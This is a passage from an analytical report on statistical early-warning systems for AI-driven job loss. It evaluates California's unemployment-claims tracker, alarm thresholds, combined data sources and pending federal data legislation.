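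One remedy is a guard band, a gap between the baseline and the present. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a system that uses a 50-day baseline and a 10-day gap, and automatically removes suspected outbreaks from the baseline. In the claims example, a 12-month gap would raise the shortfall from 40 claims to 160, and the CUSUM would detect it within months. The Farrington method has a related problem, because its trend term treats a steady rise over five years as normal growth. A monitor for AI-driven job loss should estimate that trend from years before AI could have affected jobs, although this baseline will slowly go out of date.

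Seasonal adjustment can also hide an effect or create one. If employers make AI-related cuts every January, analysts who re-estimate the seasonal pattern each year will gradually start treating those cuts as normal for January. Large shocks distort the adjustment when seasonal factors multiply the count, because a factor that raises 200,000 claims by 50,000 raises 800,000 claims by 200,000. In September 2020, the Department of Labor switched to factors that add a fixed number for this reason. Because officials revise the factors later, a monitor should save the figures as they stood on the day of each alarm.

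Recessions are harder to deal with, since they hit many of the workers whom AI should affect first. The usual answer is to run the CUSUM on the difference between exposed and less exposed occupations. If the two groups fluctuate independently, subtraction makes the series noisier. A rise of one standard deviation then becomes a rise of 0.7, which takes over 13 months to detect instead of 8. If most fluctuations come from the economy as a whole, subtraction removes them and can speed up detection. Either way, it cannot remove the effect of a recession that hits exposed occupations harder, as the 2001 and 2008 recessions hit young workers harder.

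### The Sahm rule

Economists already have a simple and well-known alarm of their own. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households in a recession. It goes off when

latest three-month average of unemployment − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 points.

In July 2024 unemployment reached 4.3 percent, after 4.1 in June and 4.0 in May. The three-month average was 4.13 percent, against a low of 3.60 a year earlier. The difference of 0.53 percentage points set off the alarm.

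Sahm said on the day the rule was triggered that she was not concerned that a recession had begun, according to Daniel's *This recession indicator is flashing red* (2024). She had already warned that immigration and other unusual changes in labor supply were probably making the rule overstate the weakness of the labor market (Fortune, 2024). People who enter the labor force and have not yet found work raise the unemployment rate even though nobody has lost a job. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) pointed out that payroll employment was still growing, which is inconsistent with a recession. No recession followed. By mid-November 2026 the rule was again below its trigger, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026).

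The rule had an excellent record but failed when unemployment rose for a reason that had been rare in the past, and an AI alarm could fail the same way. The rule also has a moving baseline, so it can miss a slow rise. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points every month, the difference would never exceed 0.48 points, and the rate could climb from 4 to 6.4 percent in five years without an alarm.

Adding a second data series can reduce false alarms. *Has the Recession Started?* (2024), by Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, applies the same formula to job vacancies, which fall in a recession, and uses the smaller of the unemployment and vacancy signals. Random blips in the two series rarely coincide, so this removes most of them and allows a lower alarm threshold. The rule treats a recession as possible at 0.3 points and as certain at 0.8 points. For July 2024, it gave a 40 percent probability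 of recession.

Michaillat later built 95,832 such indicators for *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025), keeping only rules that caught every recession in the training data with no false alarms. With so many candidates, some will have a perfect record by luck, so he also tested them on recessions outside that data. An AI alarm cannot be tested this way because there are no past episodes of AI displacement. Its designers can measure false alarms on data from before 2022, but to measure sensitivity they would have to add artificial job losses to real series, an approach similar to that of Enki and colleagues.

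### Letting costs set the limit

Statisticians often choose a limit by convention, such as three standard deviations or 5 percent. It makes more sense to start from what mistakes cost. If F is the cost of acting on a false alarm, L is the cost of failing to act on a real one, and p is the probability that the alarm is real, acting is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + L).

If a check costs $20,000 in staff time and missing a real decline costs $500,000, analysts should check whenever p is above 4 percent. If the response is a $20 million retraining program and the loss from not starting it is $30 million, the program is justified only when p is above 40 percent. Enki and colleagues suggest that 98.5 percent might be suitable for an outbreak alarm. Under this formula, that threshold makes sense only if a false alarm is about 66 times as harmful as a missed outbreak. It may suit an agency that watches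 thousands of organisms every week, but it is far too strict for deciding whether to telephone a few employers.

The same reasoning applies to choosing the limit of a CUSUM. With 10 real rises a year among 730 occupations, raising the limit from 4 to 5 avoids about 17 false alarms and adds 20 months of delay, two for each affected occupation. This is worthwhile if a false alarm costs more than 1.2 times as much as a month's delay in one occupation. The break-even ratio is 0.4 for moving from 3 to 4 and 3.3 for moving from 5 to 6. If a false alarm costs $30,000 and a month's delay costs $50,000, the ratio is 0.6, and 4 is the best of these limits. With only two real rises a year, 5 would be best at the same costs, because raising the limit would add less delay and avoid just as many false alarms.

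Nobody knows with any precision how much harm a month's delay does, and the harm depends on what help is available. An early alarm is of very little use to a state that would wait for a year of evidence before acting. Recession rules involve a similar judgment. The policy group Employ America argues that rules built to have no false alarms are useful for responding to a recession but not for preventing one, since some risk is always present before they go off. However, *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds that rules which give earlier warning are also more erratic, and the most extreme one signaled recessions an average of 17 years before they began.

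A labor monitor needs more than one alarm level because a telephone call and a retraining program justify different limits. England's COVID-19 system rated each local area red, amber or green every day. An area was red if cases exceeded the limit on at least two of the latest 14 days, or exceeded the expected number on at least 12. It was amber if cases exceeded the limit on one day, or the expected number on 10. In late summer 2020, red areas got priority for extra testing and contact tracing. A labor monitor could use a CUSUM limit of 4 for amber and 6 for red. At amber, analysts would check for data errors and call employers. At red, the state would pay for a survey of the affected occupation. Spending on retraining should wait for evidence about the cause, which neither rating provides.

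## California's unemployment-claims tracker, tested as a surveillance system

The California AI-Unemployment Tracker was the first in the country to sort unemployment claims by how exposed the claimant's last job was to AI. California launched it on June 25, 2026, under an executive order on AI and the workforce. The state's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, supplies the records, and economists at the California Policy Lab, a University of California research institute, analyze them. *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026), from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, called the tracker an early warning system that would help the state decide where to offer job-search support, retraining and advice on health coverage.

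### How the tracker scores a claim

People who file a claim pick their last occupation from a drop-down menu, and the tracker gives that occupation two scores. The potential score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* and measures how much of the work a language model could speed up. The observed score measures how often people used Claude for the occupation's tasks in December 2024 and January 2025. A claim counts as high exposure if its score is above the 75th percentile and as low exposure if it is below the 25th. For the potential score, those cutoffs are 0.49 and 0.12.

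The California Employment Development Department warns in *AI and the Labor Market* that nobody verifies the occupations claimants choose. The claims records use the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the Labor Department last revised in 1991, and the tracker has only its three-digit groups, which are very broad. One group combines bookkeepers, who have a potential score of 0.80, with stock clerks at 0.18 and sports umpires at 0.31. Its average, weighted by employment, is 0.53, so everyone in it counts as highly exposed. Stock clerks hold about a fifth of the jobs in the group. If a retail chain closed and its stock clerks filed under this code, the tracker would show more claims from workers highly exposed to AI.

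The observed score has a different problem. It measures an occupation's share of Claude use, not the share of the occupation's work that people do with Claude. Computer programmers score 6.16 percent, while data entry keyers score 0.02 percent, below the 0.107 cutoff for high exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory's later score, built from the same company's records, puts data entry keyers among the most exposed workers. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) repeated its main analysis with the later score and still found no break in the statewide trend, so the flaw probably did not change the main result.

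### What the claims show

Statewide, claims from the three exposure groups moved roughly in parallel from 2019 to May 2026, excluding the pandemic surge, which the charts omit. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 27.8 percent of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3 percent in 2023–2025. Hyman and colleagues describe this share as broadly stable and find no sign of a surge in AI-related layoffs.

Still, with about 50,000 highly exposed claims a month, a rise of 2.5 percentage points means roughly 4,100 more than the old share would give. The reason may be that more Californians now work in these occupations. If the occupations' share of employment had grown by 9 percent, their share of claims would have grown by as much without any change in a worker's risk of being laid off. According to the CDC guidelines on evaluating surveillance systems, interpreting many health events properly requires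 rates with a suitable denominator. The tracker gives the number of claims and their share of the total, but not claims per worker.

Claims did rise clearly in some groups. Highly exposed workers with a bachelor's degree filed about 13,000 claims a month in November 2022, more than 22,000 in July 2023 and about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims by graduates in occupations with low exposure had a smaller and less regular increase. In the Bay Area (here San Francisco and Silicon Valley, but not Oakland), claims by highly exposed workers rose by more than 50 percent and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. They also rose in two industries with many technology jobs, information and professional services. Claims in the information industry had returned to their earlier level by July 2026, according to UCLA's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026).

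The July 2023 peak came too early for AI to explain much of it. Jeffrey Wenger, an economist at the research organization RAND, told Route Fifty that the country was still recovering from the pandemic at the time (*California has started to track AI-related job loss*, 2026). Hyman and colleagues agree that the 2023 rise probably reflects the pandemic's aftermath, but find it harder to explain why claims were still high in 2025 and 2026.

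They go further for the Bay Area, taking the persistence as a sign that AI played a role. The data can't support this, because the average exposure of Bay Area claims began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. Something else was already pushing it up, and the same cause could have lasted. Elsewhere in the report, they accept that nobody can attribute the pattern to AI without knowing which firms adopted it.

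It is also hard to tell whether these differences are larger than chance would produce. The technical appendix compares pairs of groups each month, using one figure per group. Hyman and colleagues explain that this leaves no variation within a group from which to calculate an ordinary standard error. They could instead measure how much the same gaps changed in 2017–2019, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

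### Six layoffs with known dates

To test the tracker, Hyman and colleagues chose six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" layoffs, which took place between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the planned dates from mass-layoff notices and counted weekly claims from each employer's former staff. Before the layoffs, former staff filed about 100 claims a week, which is consistent with ordinary turnover. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for weeks, and a disproportionate number came from highly exposed occupations. About 58 percent of the affected workers filed claims within ten weeks, after an adjustment for normal turnover.

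More than half of the workers claimed benefits, even though California pays at most $450 a week, which would replace only 15 percent of the pay of a software developer who had earned $3,000 a week. This settles a reasonable doubt about whether well-paid office workers bother to claim. The test also shows that the occupation codes, despite their faults, tend to identify the right kind of worker.

The test does not show that the tracker would have found these layoffs by itself. The researchers already knew the employers and the dates, and they looked up claims by employer, which users of the public tracker cannot do. Even if all six layoffs had fallen in the same month and produced 600 claims every week, they would have added at most about 2,000 claims to the roughly 50,000 that workers in highly exposed occupations file each month. The California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about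 the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) concludes that the tracker can detect "known AI-related displacement episodes in near real time," which does not cover episodes that researchers don't already know about.

The test also cannot show whether the tracker distinguishes AI layoffs from others. If the same companies had laid off the same people because of a bad year, the claims would have looked identical. Six similar layoffs that nobody had attributed to AI would have made a useful comparison.

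Announced mass layoffs are the easiest case for the tracker to detect, because many people lose their jobs on a known date. Suppose instead that an insurer with 1,000 claims clerks stops replacing those who leave. If 1.6 percent leave each month, the usual rate in finance and insurance, it will have 176 fewer clerks after a year. Hardly any of those who left will file a claim, because people who quit usually cannot collect benefits. Hyman and colleagues did not test a case like this, and the tracker would almost certainly miss it.

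They could still simulate a rise in layoffs, as Buehler and colleagues recommend, to find out how gradual a rise the tracker can detect. For example, they could add 500, 1,000 or 2,000 claims a month to the figures for 2017–2019 and ask analysts who did not know the dates to say when the rise began.

### Who files a claim

Most unemployed Americans do not apply for benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that only 26 percent of unemployed people who had worked in the past year had applied (*Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients*, 2023).

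| Unemployed people who had worked in the past year, 2022 | Share who had applied |
|---|---|
| Lost a job or finished a temporary one | 37% |
| Quit | 11% |
| Ages 16 to 24 | 8% |
| Ages 25 to 54 | 31% |
| Ages 55 and over | 35% |
| High school graduates without college, 25 and over | 36% |
| College graduates, 25 and over | 23% |

The 37 percent for job losers can't be compared directly with the 58 percent in California's test. Some people in the national survey had just lost their jobs and would apply later, and the survey left out anyone who had already found new work. But people who lose their jobs in a large, well-publicized layoff are probably also more likely to learn about benefits than people dismissed alone from small firms.

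Young people are the main group the tracker misses. Those who have never had a job cannot claim, and many others have not worked long enough to qualify. The payroll evidence suggests that any effect of AI appears first among workers aged 22 to 25, mostly through slower hiring. Graduates who miss out on jobs this way file no claims, so the tracker could stay flat even if there were many of them.

Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims among younger workers, and note that this is unsurprising because young people seldom claim. The result is therefore not evidence against the payroll studies. Slower hiring might even reduce claims, because new employees are often the first to be laid off and firms that hire less have fewer of them. The online chart leaves out claimants aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are too erratic, but the downloadable data include them.

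The share of people who claim can also change. In December 2020, nearly 90 percent of unemployed or underemployed Californians were receiving benefits, up from 50 to 60 percent earlier in the pandemic, according to the California Policy Lab's *New Research Finds Dramatic Increase in the Share of Unemployed Workers* (2021). Emergency programs had made benefits much easier to get, so a change that large is unlikely in normal times, but a small one would still matter. If the share of exposed graduates who claim rose from 23 to 28 percent, their claims would rise from 13,000 to 16,000 a month with no extra layoffs.

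A plausible reason for such a change is that exposed workers who lose their jobs are taking longer to find new ones, as Kaymak found, and people who search for longer are more likely to claim. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, 19 percent of those unemployed for less than five weeks had applied, compared with 37 percent of those unemployed for 15 to 26 weeks. Hyman and colleagues take the rise in graduates' claims as evidence that employers are laying off more people as well as hiring fewer, but slower hiring alone could produce at least part of that rise.

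### The monthly updates

The tracker's monthly updates report the average number of highly exposed claims over the latest three months.

| Data month, 2026 | Potential measure | Observed measure |
|---|---|---|
| July | 52,300 to 52,800 (+1.0%) | 70,300 to 72,500 (+3.1%) |
| August | 52,800 to 52,200 (−1.2%) | 72,500 to 71,800 (−1.0%) |
| September | 52,200 to 49,900 (−4.4%) | 71,800 to 65,300 (−9.1%) |
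| October, seasonally adjusted | 50,500 to 49,800 (−1.3%) | 65,800 to 64,500 (−2.0%) |

The September update seems to contradict itself. Hyman and colleagues reported a modest increase in seasonally adjusted claims, followed by a fall of 2,300 in the three-month average. Both can be true because they compare different months. The increase was from August to September, after removing the usual seasonal pattern. The average had no seasonal adjustment, and when it moved forward a month, September replaced June:

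change in average = (September claims − June claims) / 3.

A fall of 2,300 in the average therefore means about 6,900 fewer claims in September than in June. Claims usually peak around midsummer, so much of that drop was probably seasonal. Someone could have made the news look worse or better by choosing which of the two figures to quote.

In October the researchers switched to a seasonally adjusted average, which is a clear improvement. The switch also raised September's figure on the potential measure from 49,900 to 50,500, so the October row is not directly comparable with the one above it. Each update describes the latest change as within the range of recent fluctuations, but none gives that range. The researchers have not published an alarm rule either, so nobody outside the project can tell how large a rise they would consider unusual.

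### How many layoffs could pass unseen

Suppose the average ordinarily moves by as much as 2,000 claims a month. That is close to the largest change so far on the potential measure. A rise of 2,000 would then look normal, and at a claiming rate of 58 percent it would represent

2,000 / 0.58 ≈ 3,400 layoffs a month,

or about 41,000 over a year. If fewer people claim, the tracker could miss many more.

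| Share of laid-off workers who claim | Layoffs a month behind 2,000 claims | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (the six announced layoffs) | 3,400 | 41,000 |
| 37% (job losers nationally) | 5,400 | 65,000 |
| 23% (unemployed graduates nationally) | 8,700 | 104,000 |
| 8% (unemployed people aged 16 to 24 nationally) | 25,000 | 300,000 |

The lower rows probably overstate the problem, because the 23 and 8 percent figures include people who quit. Still, employers nationwide attributed about 13,000 announced job cuts a month to AI in 2026. If a quarter of those had been in California, that would be about 3,200 a month, just below the detection floor in the first row. The tracker could therefore show no surge even if all the announced cuts happened and were due to AI.

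This is quite good by the standards of labor data. California has about 18 million payroll jobs. If a quarter of them are highly exposed, 41,000 is 0.9 percent of that group. If those 41,000 workers each stayed unemployed for five months, about 17,000 would be out of work at any one time, which would raise the group's unemployment rate by 0.4 percentage points. The national household survey can reliably detect a difference only if it widens by about 1.2 points.

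A sudden event is harder to see because the three-month average spreads it out. One month's layoffs would have to produce 6,000 extra claims to raise the average by 2,000, and that would take more than 10,000 people losing their jobs.

The smallest rise in layoffs the tracker could detect also depends heavily on how much claims normally vary. If the seasonally adjusted average usually moves by only 700, as it did in October, a rise representing about 1,200 layoffs a month would stand out. On the observed measure, which fell by 6,500 in September, the smallest detectable rise would be about 11,200 layoffs a month. Four updates are too few to show how much claims typically vary, but the state could easily calculate this from its claims data, which go back to 2017. Even if the monthly figures had a standard deviation of 2,000 claims, a cumulative sum would detect a lasting rise of 2,000 in about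 eight months, after some 28,000 layoffs.

### Nine attributes

The CDC guidelines list nine attributes for judging a surveillance system. They leave the standards to the evaluator, so the ratings below are a matter of judgment.

| Attribute | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity: ease of operation | Good | It uses records the state already collects, although matching them to exposure scores takes several steps |
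| Flexibility: ability to adapt | Good | Analysts can change the scores and cutoffs without changing the claim form |
| Data quality: complete and valid records | Fair | Few claims lack an occupation, but the codes are broad and unverified |
| Acceptability: willingness to take part | Good | Claimants file in order to be paid, and employers have no new form to fill in |
| Sensitivity: share of true cases found | Fair for mass layoffs, very poor for unfilled posts | About 58 percent claimed after six announced layoffs; people who were never hired file nothing |
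| Positive predictive value: share of counted cases that are real | Poor | Most highly exposed claims have nothing to do with AI |
| Representativeness: accurate picture of who is affected | Poor | Young people, graduates and the self-employed are underrepresented or missing |
| Timeliness: speed | Very good | Figures usually come out 12 to 17 days after the month ends, although those for June 2026 took more than three weeks |
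| Stability: reliable operation | Good in normal times | The department stopped taking new claims for two weeks in September 2020 to deal with a backlog |

The timeliness rating applies to the statewide total. Claims can arrive ten weeks or more after a layoff, and late ones lead to revisions. If an employer dismissed staff on September 1, the first claims would appear in the October 15 release, but the three-month average would not reflect the full effect until December 17. Figures by industry are much slower. Hyman and colleagues expect to see an effect first in technology industries, but the industry figures in the June 2026 report stopped at the second quarter of 2025, a year earlier.

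Positive predictive value is low because people in exposed occupations lost jobs long before ChatGPT. If their share of claims would otherwise have stayed at 27.8 percent, and AI caused the entire rise to 30.3 percent, AI would account for about 8 percent of highly exposed claims, and the other 92 percent would have happened anyway. The researchers do not present these claims as a count of jobs lost to AI, but anyone who sees a headline about 50,000 "AI-exposed" claims could easily take it for one. Hyman told Route Fifty that the findings are an early signal, not a call for any particular policy.

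The tracker's main result so far has been negative. The governor's office announced that the first data showed "no evidence of rising unemployment from AI", although the tracker measures claims, not unemployment. How reassuring this result is depends on the probability that no outbreak is occurring when a system gives no signal, which Buehler and colleagues call predictive value negative. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI is displacing Californians on a serious scale, and that the tracker gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If employers displace people mainly through layoffs, and the tracker would detect this 80 percent of the time, the lack of a signal raises the probability that there is no serious displacement from 70 to 92 percent. If they do it mainly by leaving posts unfilled, and the tracker would detect this only 10 percent of the time, the probability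 rises from 70 to 71 percent.

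## Combining the sources into one system

California's tracker would probably detect a wave of layoffs but miss a hiring freeze. Payroll records can show the freeze but not its cause. AI usage records may give earlier warning of both layoffs and hiring freezes, but they also point to many occupations where nobody has lost work. A monitoring system can still use all three sources if its operators decide in advance which actions each one may trigger.

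The table gives each source one of three roles: watch, alarm or confirm. A watch source can only add an occupation to a list for closer attention. An alarm source can trigger an investigation, and a confirm source can support a public statement that AI caused the job loss.

| Layer | Source | Lag | Main blind spot | Permitted role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to look | AI companies' usage records | Days to collect, often months to publish | Employers' staffing decisions | Watch |
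| Where to look | Census survey of firms' AI use | Under a month | Number of jobs affected | Watch |
| What changed | Payroll records | Weeks, with monthly updates | New firms and other firms outside the file | Alarm |
| What changed | Unemployment claims by occupation | About two weeks after the month ends | People whom nobody hired | Alarm |
| Why it changed | Wage records linked to firms' AI use | About nine months, plus research time | Losses at firms whose rivals adopted AI | Confirm |

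The nine-month figure is Goldschlag's estimate of the lag in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which come from the same wage records. The Current Population Survey is too small to support alarms about single occupations, but it can serve as a regular check on the payroll file.

A watch list cuts false alarms by allowing a higher alarm limit for occupations that aren't on it. Suppose claims really rise in 10 of 730 occupations each year. With a cumulative-sum limit of 4 for all 730, there are about 26 false alarms a year, and only 28 percent of alarms are real. Now suppose usage records and surveys are used to put 60 occupations on the watch list, including 8 of those 10. If the limit stays at 4 for the 60 and rises to 6 for the other 670, false alarms fall to about five a year, and 65 percent of alarms are real. The two rises outside the list still trigger alarms, but about four months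 later than they would with a limit of 4.

If the watch list were no better than chance, it would contain only about one of the ten. The false-alarm rate would be the same, but the other nine alarms would come four months late. A poor watch list therefore delays detection, but the delay is tolerable enough to justify using sources as imperfect as exposure scores.

### When two signals agree

Another way to reduce false alarms is to act only when two trackers agree. Suppose AI is displacing workers in 50 of 1,000 groups of workers, and each tracker has an 80 percent chance of raising an alarm for an affected group and a 5 percent chance for an unaffected one. One tracker alone would raise 40 true alarms and about 48 false ones, so 46 percent of its alarms would be real. If the trackers' errors are independent, both would raise an alarm for 32 affected groups and about 2 unaffected ones, so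 93 percent of the joint alarms would be real.

Independence does most of the work in that calculation. If a is each tracker's false-alarm rate and r is the correlation between their false alarms,

chance of a joint false alarm = a² + r × a(1 − a).

The next table keeps the number of true joint alarms at 32 and changes only r.

| Correlation between false alarms | Chance of a joint false alarm | Share of joint alarms that are real |
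|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 4.1% | 45% |

At a correlation of 0.8, two trackers that agree are no more reliable than one. Requiring both to agree also lowers the share of affected groups detected from 80 percent to 64 percent.

Trackers that share an exposure score could easily have closely related errors. The Stanford payroll study and one of California's two measures both use the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, which put many workers in finance, information and professional services in the exposed group. If a rise in interest rates hit those industries, payroll employment would fall and unemployment claims would rise in the same months. The two trackers use different records with unrelated sampling errors, but both would wrongly indicate that AI was the cause. A third tracker using the same scores would probably show the same false signal.

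Changing the exposure score that one tracker uses would help only a little, because most scores rank office work high. Pairing an exposure-based tracker with a signal that uses no score, such as the number of jobs left unfilled at firms that say they have moved tasks to AI, would be better.

Designers can also estimate the correlation from years before generative AI. Over 80 quarters, two independent trackers would produce about 0.2 joint false alarms on average, while two trackers with a correlation of 0.8 would produce about three. The Stanford payroll data start in 2018 and California's claims data in 2017, so this estimate would need older series, such as the Quarterly Workforce Indicators.

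### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both miss, which agreement between the sources does not reveal. Biologists devised the method to count fish and other animals, and epidemiologists use it with lists of patients.

Suppose a state has a list of 600 workers whose employers reported replacing them with AI. It also has a list of 400 claimants whose interviews and employers' records meet the standard for a probable case. Matching the names shows that 120 people are on both. The claimant list therefore contains 120 of the employers' 600 cases, or 20 percent. If it also contains 20 percent of all cases, then

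estimated total = 600 × 400 / 120 = 2,000.

Of the estimated 2,000 cases, the two lists together include 880, so about 1,120 are on neither. Chance alone gives the estimate of 2,000 a margin of error of roughly 260 either way.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. This assumption is unlikely to hold for job loss, because people who lose their jobs in a large, well-publicized layoff are more likely both to appear in an employer's report and to claim benefits. The next table shows an example with 1,000 cases from large firms and 2,000 from small ones.

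| | True cases | On employers' list | On claimants' list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Small firms | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 2,000 |
| All firms together | 3,000 | 600 | 400 | 155 | 1,548 |

Combining large and small firms produces an estimate of about half the true number, even though the lists are independent within each group. Estimating each group separately removes the bias, but the small-firm estimate depends on only five people who appear on both lists. Two more matches would lower that estimate from 2,000 to about 1,430.

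Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If severance pay stops many workers on the employers' list from claiming benefits, fewer people appear on both lists. With 60 matches instead of 120, the original example would give an estimate of 4,000. Misspelled names and wrong identity numbers also inflate the estimate because they hide true matches. A third list lets analysts estimate some of the dependence between pairs of lists, but they still have to assume something about the people missing from all three.

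Even with adjustments, capture-recapture cannot count people who had no chance of appearing on any list. If employers also left 3,000 jobs unfilled, and nobody reported them or claimed benefits for them, the estimate in the original example would still be 2,000. The method is therefore best suited to counting layoffs. It also requires every name on the lists to be a real case of AI displacement, which is hard to ensure.

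### What to do after an alarm

Investigators of a suspected outbreak usually begin by checking whether it is real. They then interview patients, look for something the patients have in common, and compare them with people who stayed well. If 70 percent of the sick guests at a wedding ate the salad, that means little until investigators know what share of the healthy guests ate it.

After a labor alarm, analysts would spend the first days checking whether a change in the data caused it, such as a large client leaving the payroll file or a new menu of occupations on the claim form. The state would then interview a random sample of recent claimants from the affected occupation, whose names and former employers it already has. The sample should be random because volunteers are likely to be the people most convinced that AI took their jobs. With 400 completed interviews, the margin of error for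 any percentage is at most 5 points.

Interviewers should ask what the worker did all day, who or what does that work now, and whether the employer refilled the post. They should then ask the former employer the same questions and request any project plans or staffing records from the time. A worker may not know that the office moved the work abroad, and a manager may prefer not to mention that software now does it, so each can correct the other.

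The comparison group would be people in the same occupation who kept their jobs. For example, researchers might interview 200 claims clerks who were laid off and 200 who were not.

| | AI handled claims at the employer | AI did not |
|---|---|---|
| Laid off | 120 | 80 |
| Kept their jobs | 80 | 120 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of working at an AI-using employer in the two groups:

(120/80) / (80/120) = 2.25.

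Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 3.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. While layoffs are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the layoff rates. If AI caused the whole difference, its share of all the layoffs would be

0.60 × (1 − 1/2.25) = 33 percent,

where 0.60 is the share of laid-off clerks whose employers used AI. Insurers in trouble may be quicker both to buy AI and to dismiss people, so a third is an upper estimate if that explains part of the difference.

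To find losses through slower hiring, the state would also have to ask employers which jobs they left unfilled and interview a random sample of recent graduates drawn from university records.

Linked records provide a stronger test, though a slower one. The Census Bureau could match firms' answers to its detailed AI questions with their wage records and compare the roughly 21,000 adopters with the other firms:

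estimated effect = change in employment at adopters − change at similar non-adopters.

If employment fell 9 percent at adopters and 4 percent at the others, the estimated loss is 5 percentage points. Analysts would then repeat the calculation for the years before adoption. If adopters were already falling behind by 3 points a year, AI could account for only about 2 of the 5 points. Analysts would also compare industries with high and low AI use, to include losses at firms whose rivals adopted AI.

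Most American wage records do not include occupations, so an insurer that replaced 50 clerks with 50 programmers would show no change in headcount.

### The Economic Innovation Group's eleven recommendations

Goldschlag's review for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington policy organization, makes eleven recommendations. They fit the three layers fairly well.

| Layer | Recommendations |
|---|---|
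| Where to look | Ask about AI every year in the Annual Business Survey and more often in the Census Bureau's fast survey of firms; add AI questions to the Current Population Survey; standardize AI companies' usage data; count new AI businesses |
| What changed | Add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators; add data from the National Directory of New Hires; link more university records; ask about AI in the survey of job openings and turnover |
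| Why it changed | Link firms' answers about AI to wage records; match AI companies' customer lists to official records; support research with confidential records |

Adding occupations to wage records would help most, because analysts could then follow young clerks or programmers without relying on one payroll company. According to Goldschlag, the Census Bureau could take occupations from income tax returns, which researchers have begun to do, or states could collect them from employers, as Washington state does. Using tax returns would add no work for employers, but people file them only once a year, so the occupations could be out of date. At the Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili also asked for occupations to be added to wage records and for a timely measure of people starting to work for themselves, according to Roll Call.

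Goldschlag argues that this would make partnerships with payroll companies such as ADP unnecessary. That may be right for research, but it seems wrong for early warning because the data lag by three quarters. The directory of new hires could remove much of this delay. Employers must report each new hire within 20 days, and states pass the records on at least twice a month, so a fall in hiring could be visible in little more than a month. But Congress created the directory to help collect child support, and the law restricts other uses.

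### The Labor Department's hub

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2025), by Sam Manning of the research institute GovAI, proposes four tasks for it:

- agree with leading AI developers on a standard for sharing anonymous usage statistics
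- obtain data on employment, wages and hiring from payroll and recruitment companies
- add AI questions to federal surveys, including one about spending on AI
- appoint a voluntary committee of economists to analyze the combined data and publish regular forecasts

The department has made some progress on the first two. In April 2026 its chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said the hub would open in "the coming months," according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reported in August that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies sharing data and said the findings would be public.

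The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have promised data and insights. They include four of the six AI developers in Manning's plan, but not Anthropic or xAI. Of the four payroll and recruitment companies in the plan, LinkedIn and Indeed have joined, while ADP and Revelio Labs have not. Without Anthropic and ADP, the hub lacks the sources of the best-known usage index and payroll study. It does have Workday and UKG, which also sell payroll software. By late 2026 it had apparently published no findings.

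### Two bills in the Senate

The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a bipartisan bill that Republican Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in December 2025, would write the hub into law. It would also add AI questions to five federal surveys and start a voluntary program for companies to share anonymous data on AI use. The Census Bureau would have 18 months to publish its first figures on how workers move between at least 15 occupations that AI may affect. The Labor Department would publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations, each with a range of uncertainty, and later score them against what happened. Few economic forecasters have their forecasts scored this way, and the scores would show how much to trust the department's forecasts.

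The bill authorizes $53.5 million over five years, less than one year's cost of the proposed modernization of the Current Population Survey. None of it is new money for the hub or the survey questions. The bill would also require employers to report AI in layoff notices if it was "a substantial factor." This is a higher bar than "a factor," the wording in Roll Call's summary, and is close to the test in California's law. The bill had a subcommittee hearing in July 2026 and apparently no vote since.

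The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S.4476), a U.S. Senate bill, deals mainly with data on AI use. Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Ted Budd introduced it on April 30, 2026, and the Senate referred it to committee. AI companies and their large customers could choose to send the Bureau of Labor Statistics usage totals by type of task, place and age group. The bureau would publish them in a combined database with common categories, so people switching from one company's product to another would no longer distort the figures.

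For early warning, though, the bill has serious faults. Companies could submit only data at least 91 days old, so the database would be slower than some of the reports Anthropic already publishes. The suggested categories, such as writing, coding and research, are too broad to identify an occupation. The bill also prohibits companies from submitting data about particular employers, so nobody could use the submissions to compare firms that adopt AI with those that don't. A smaller provision to set up a working group on publishing labor data by both age and occupation may be more useful, because anyone tracking young workers needs that data.

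### Voluntary or compulsory

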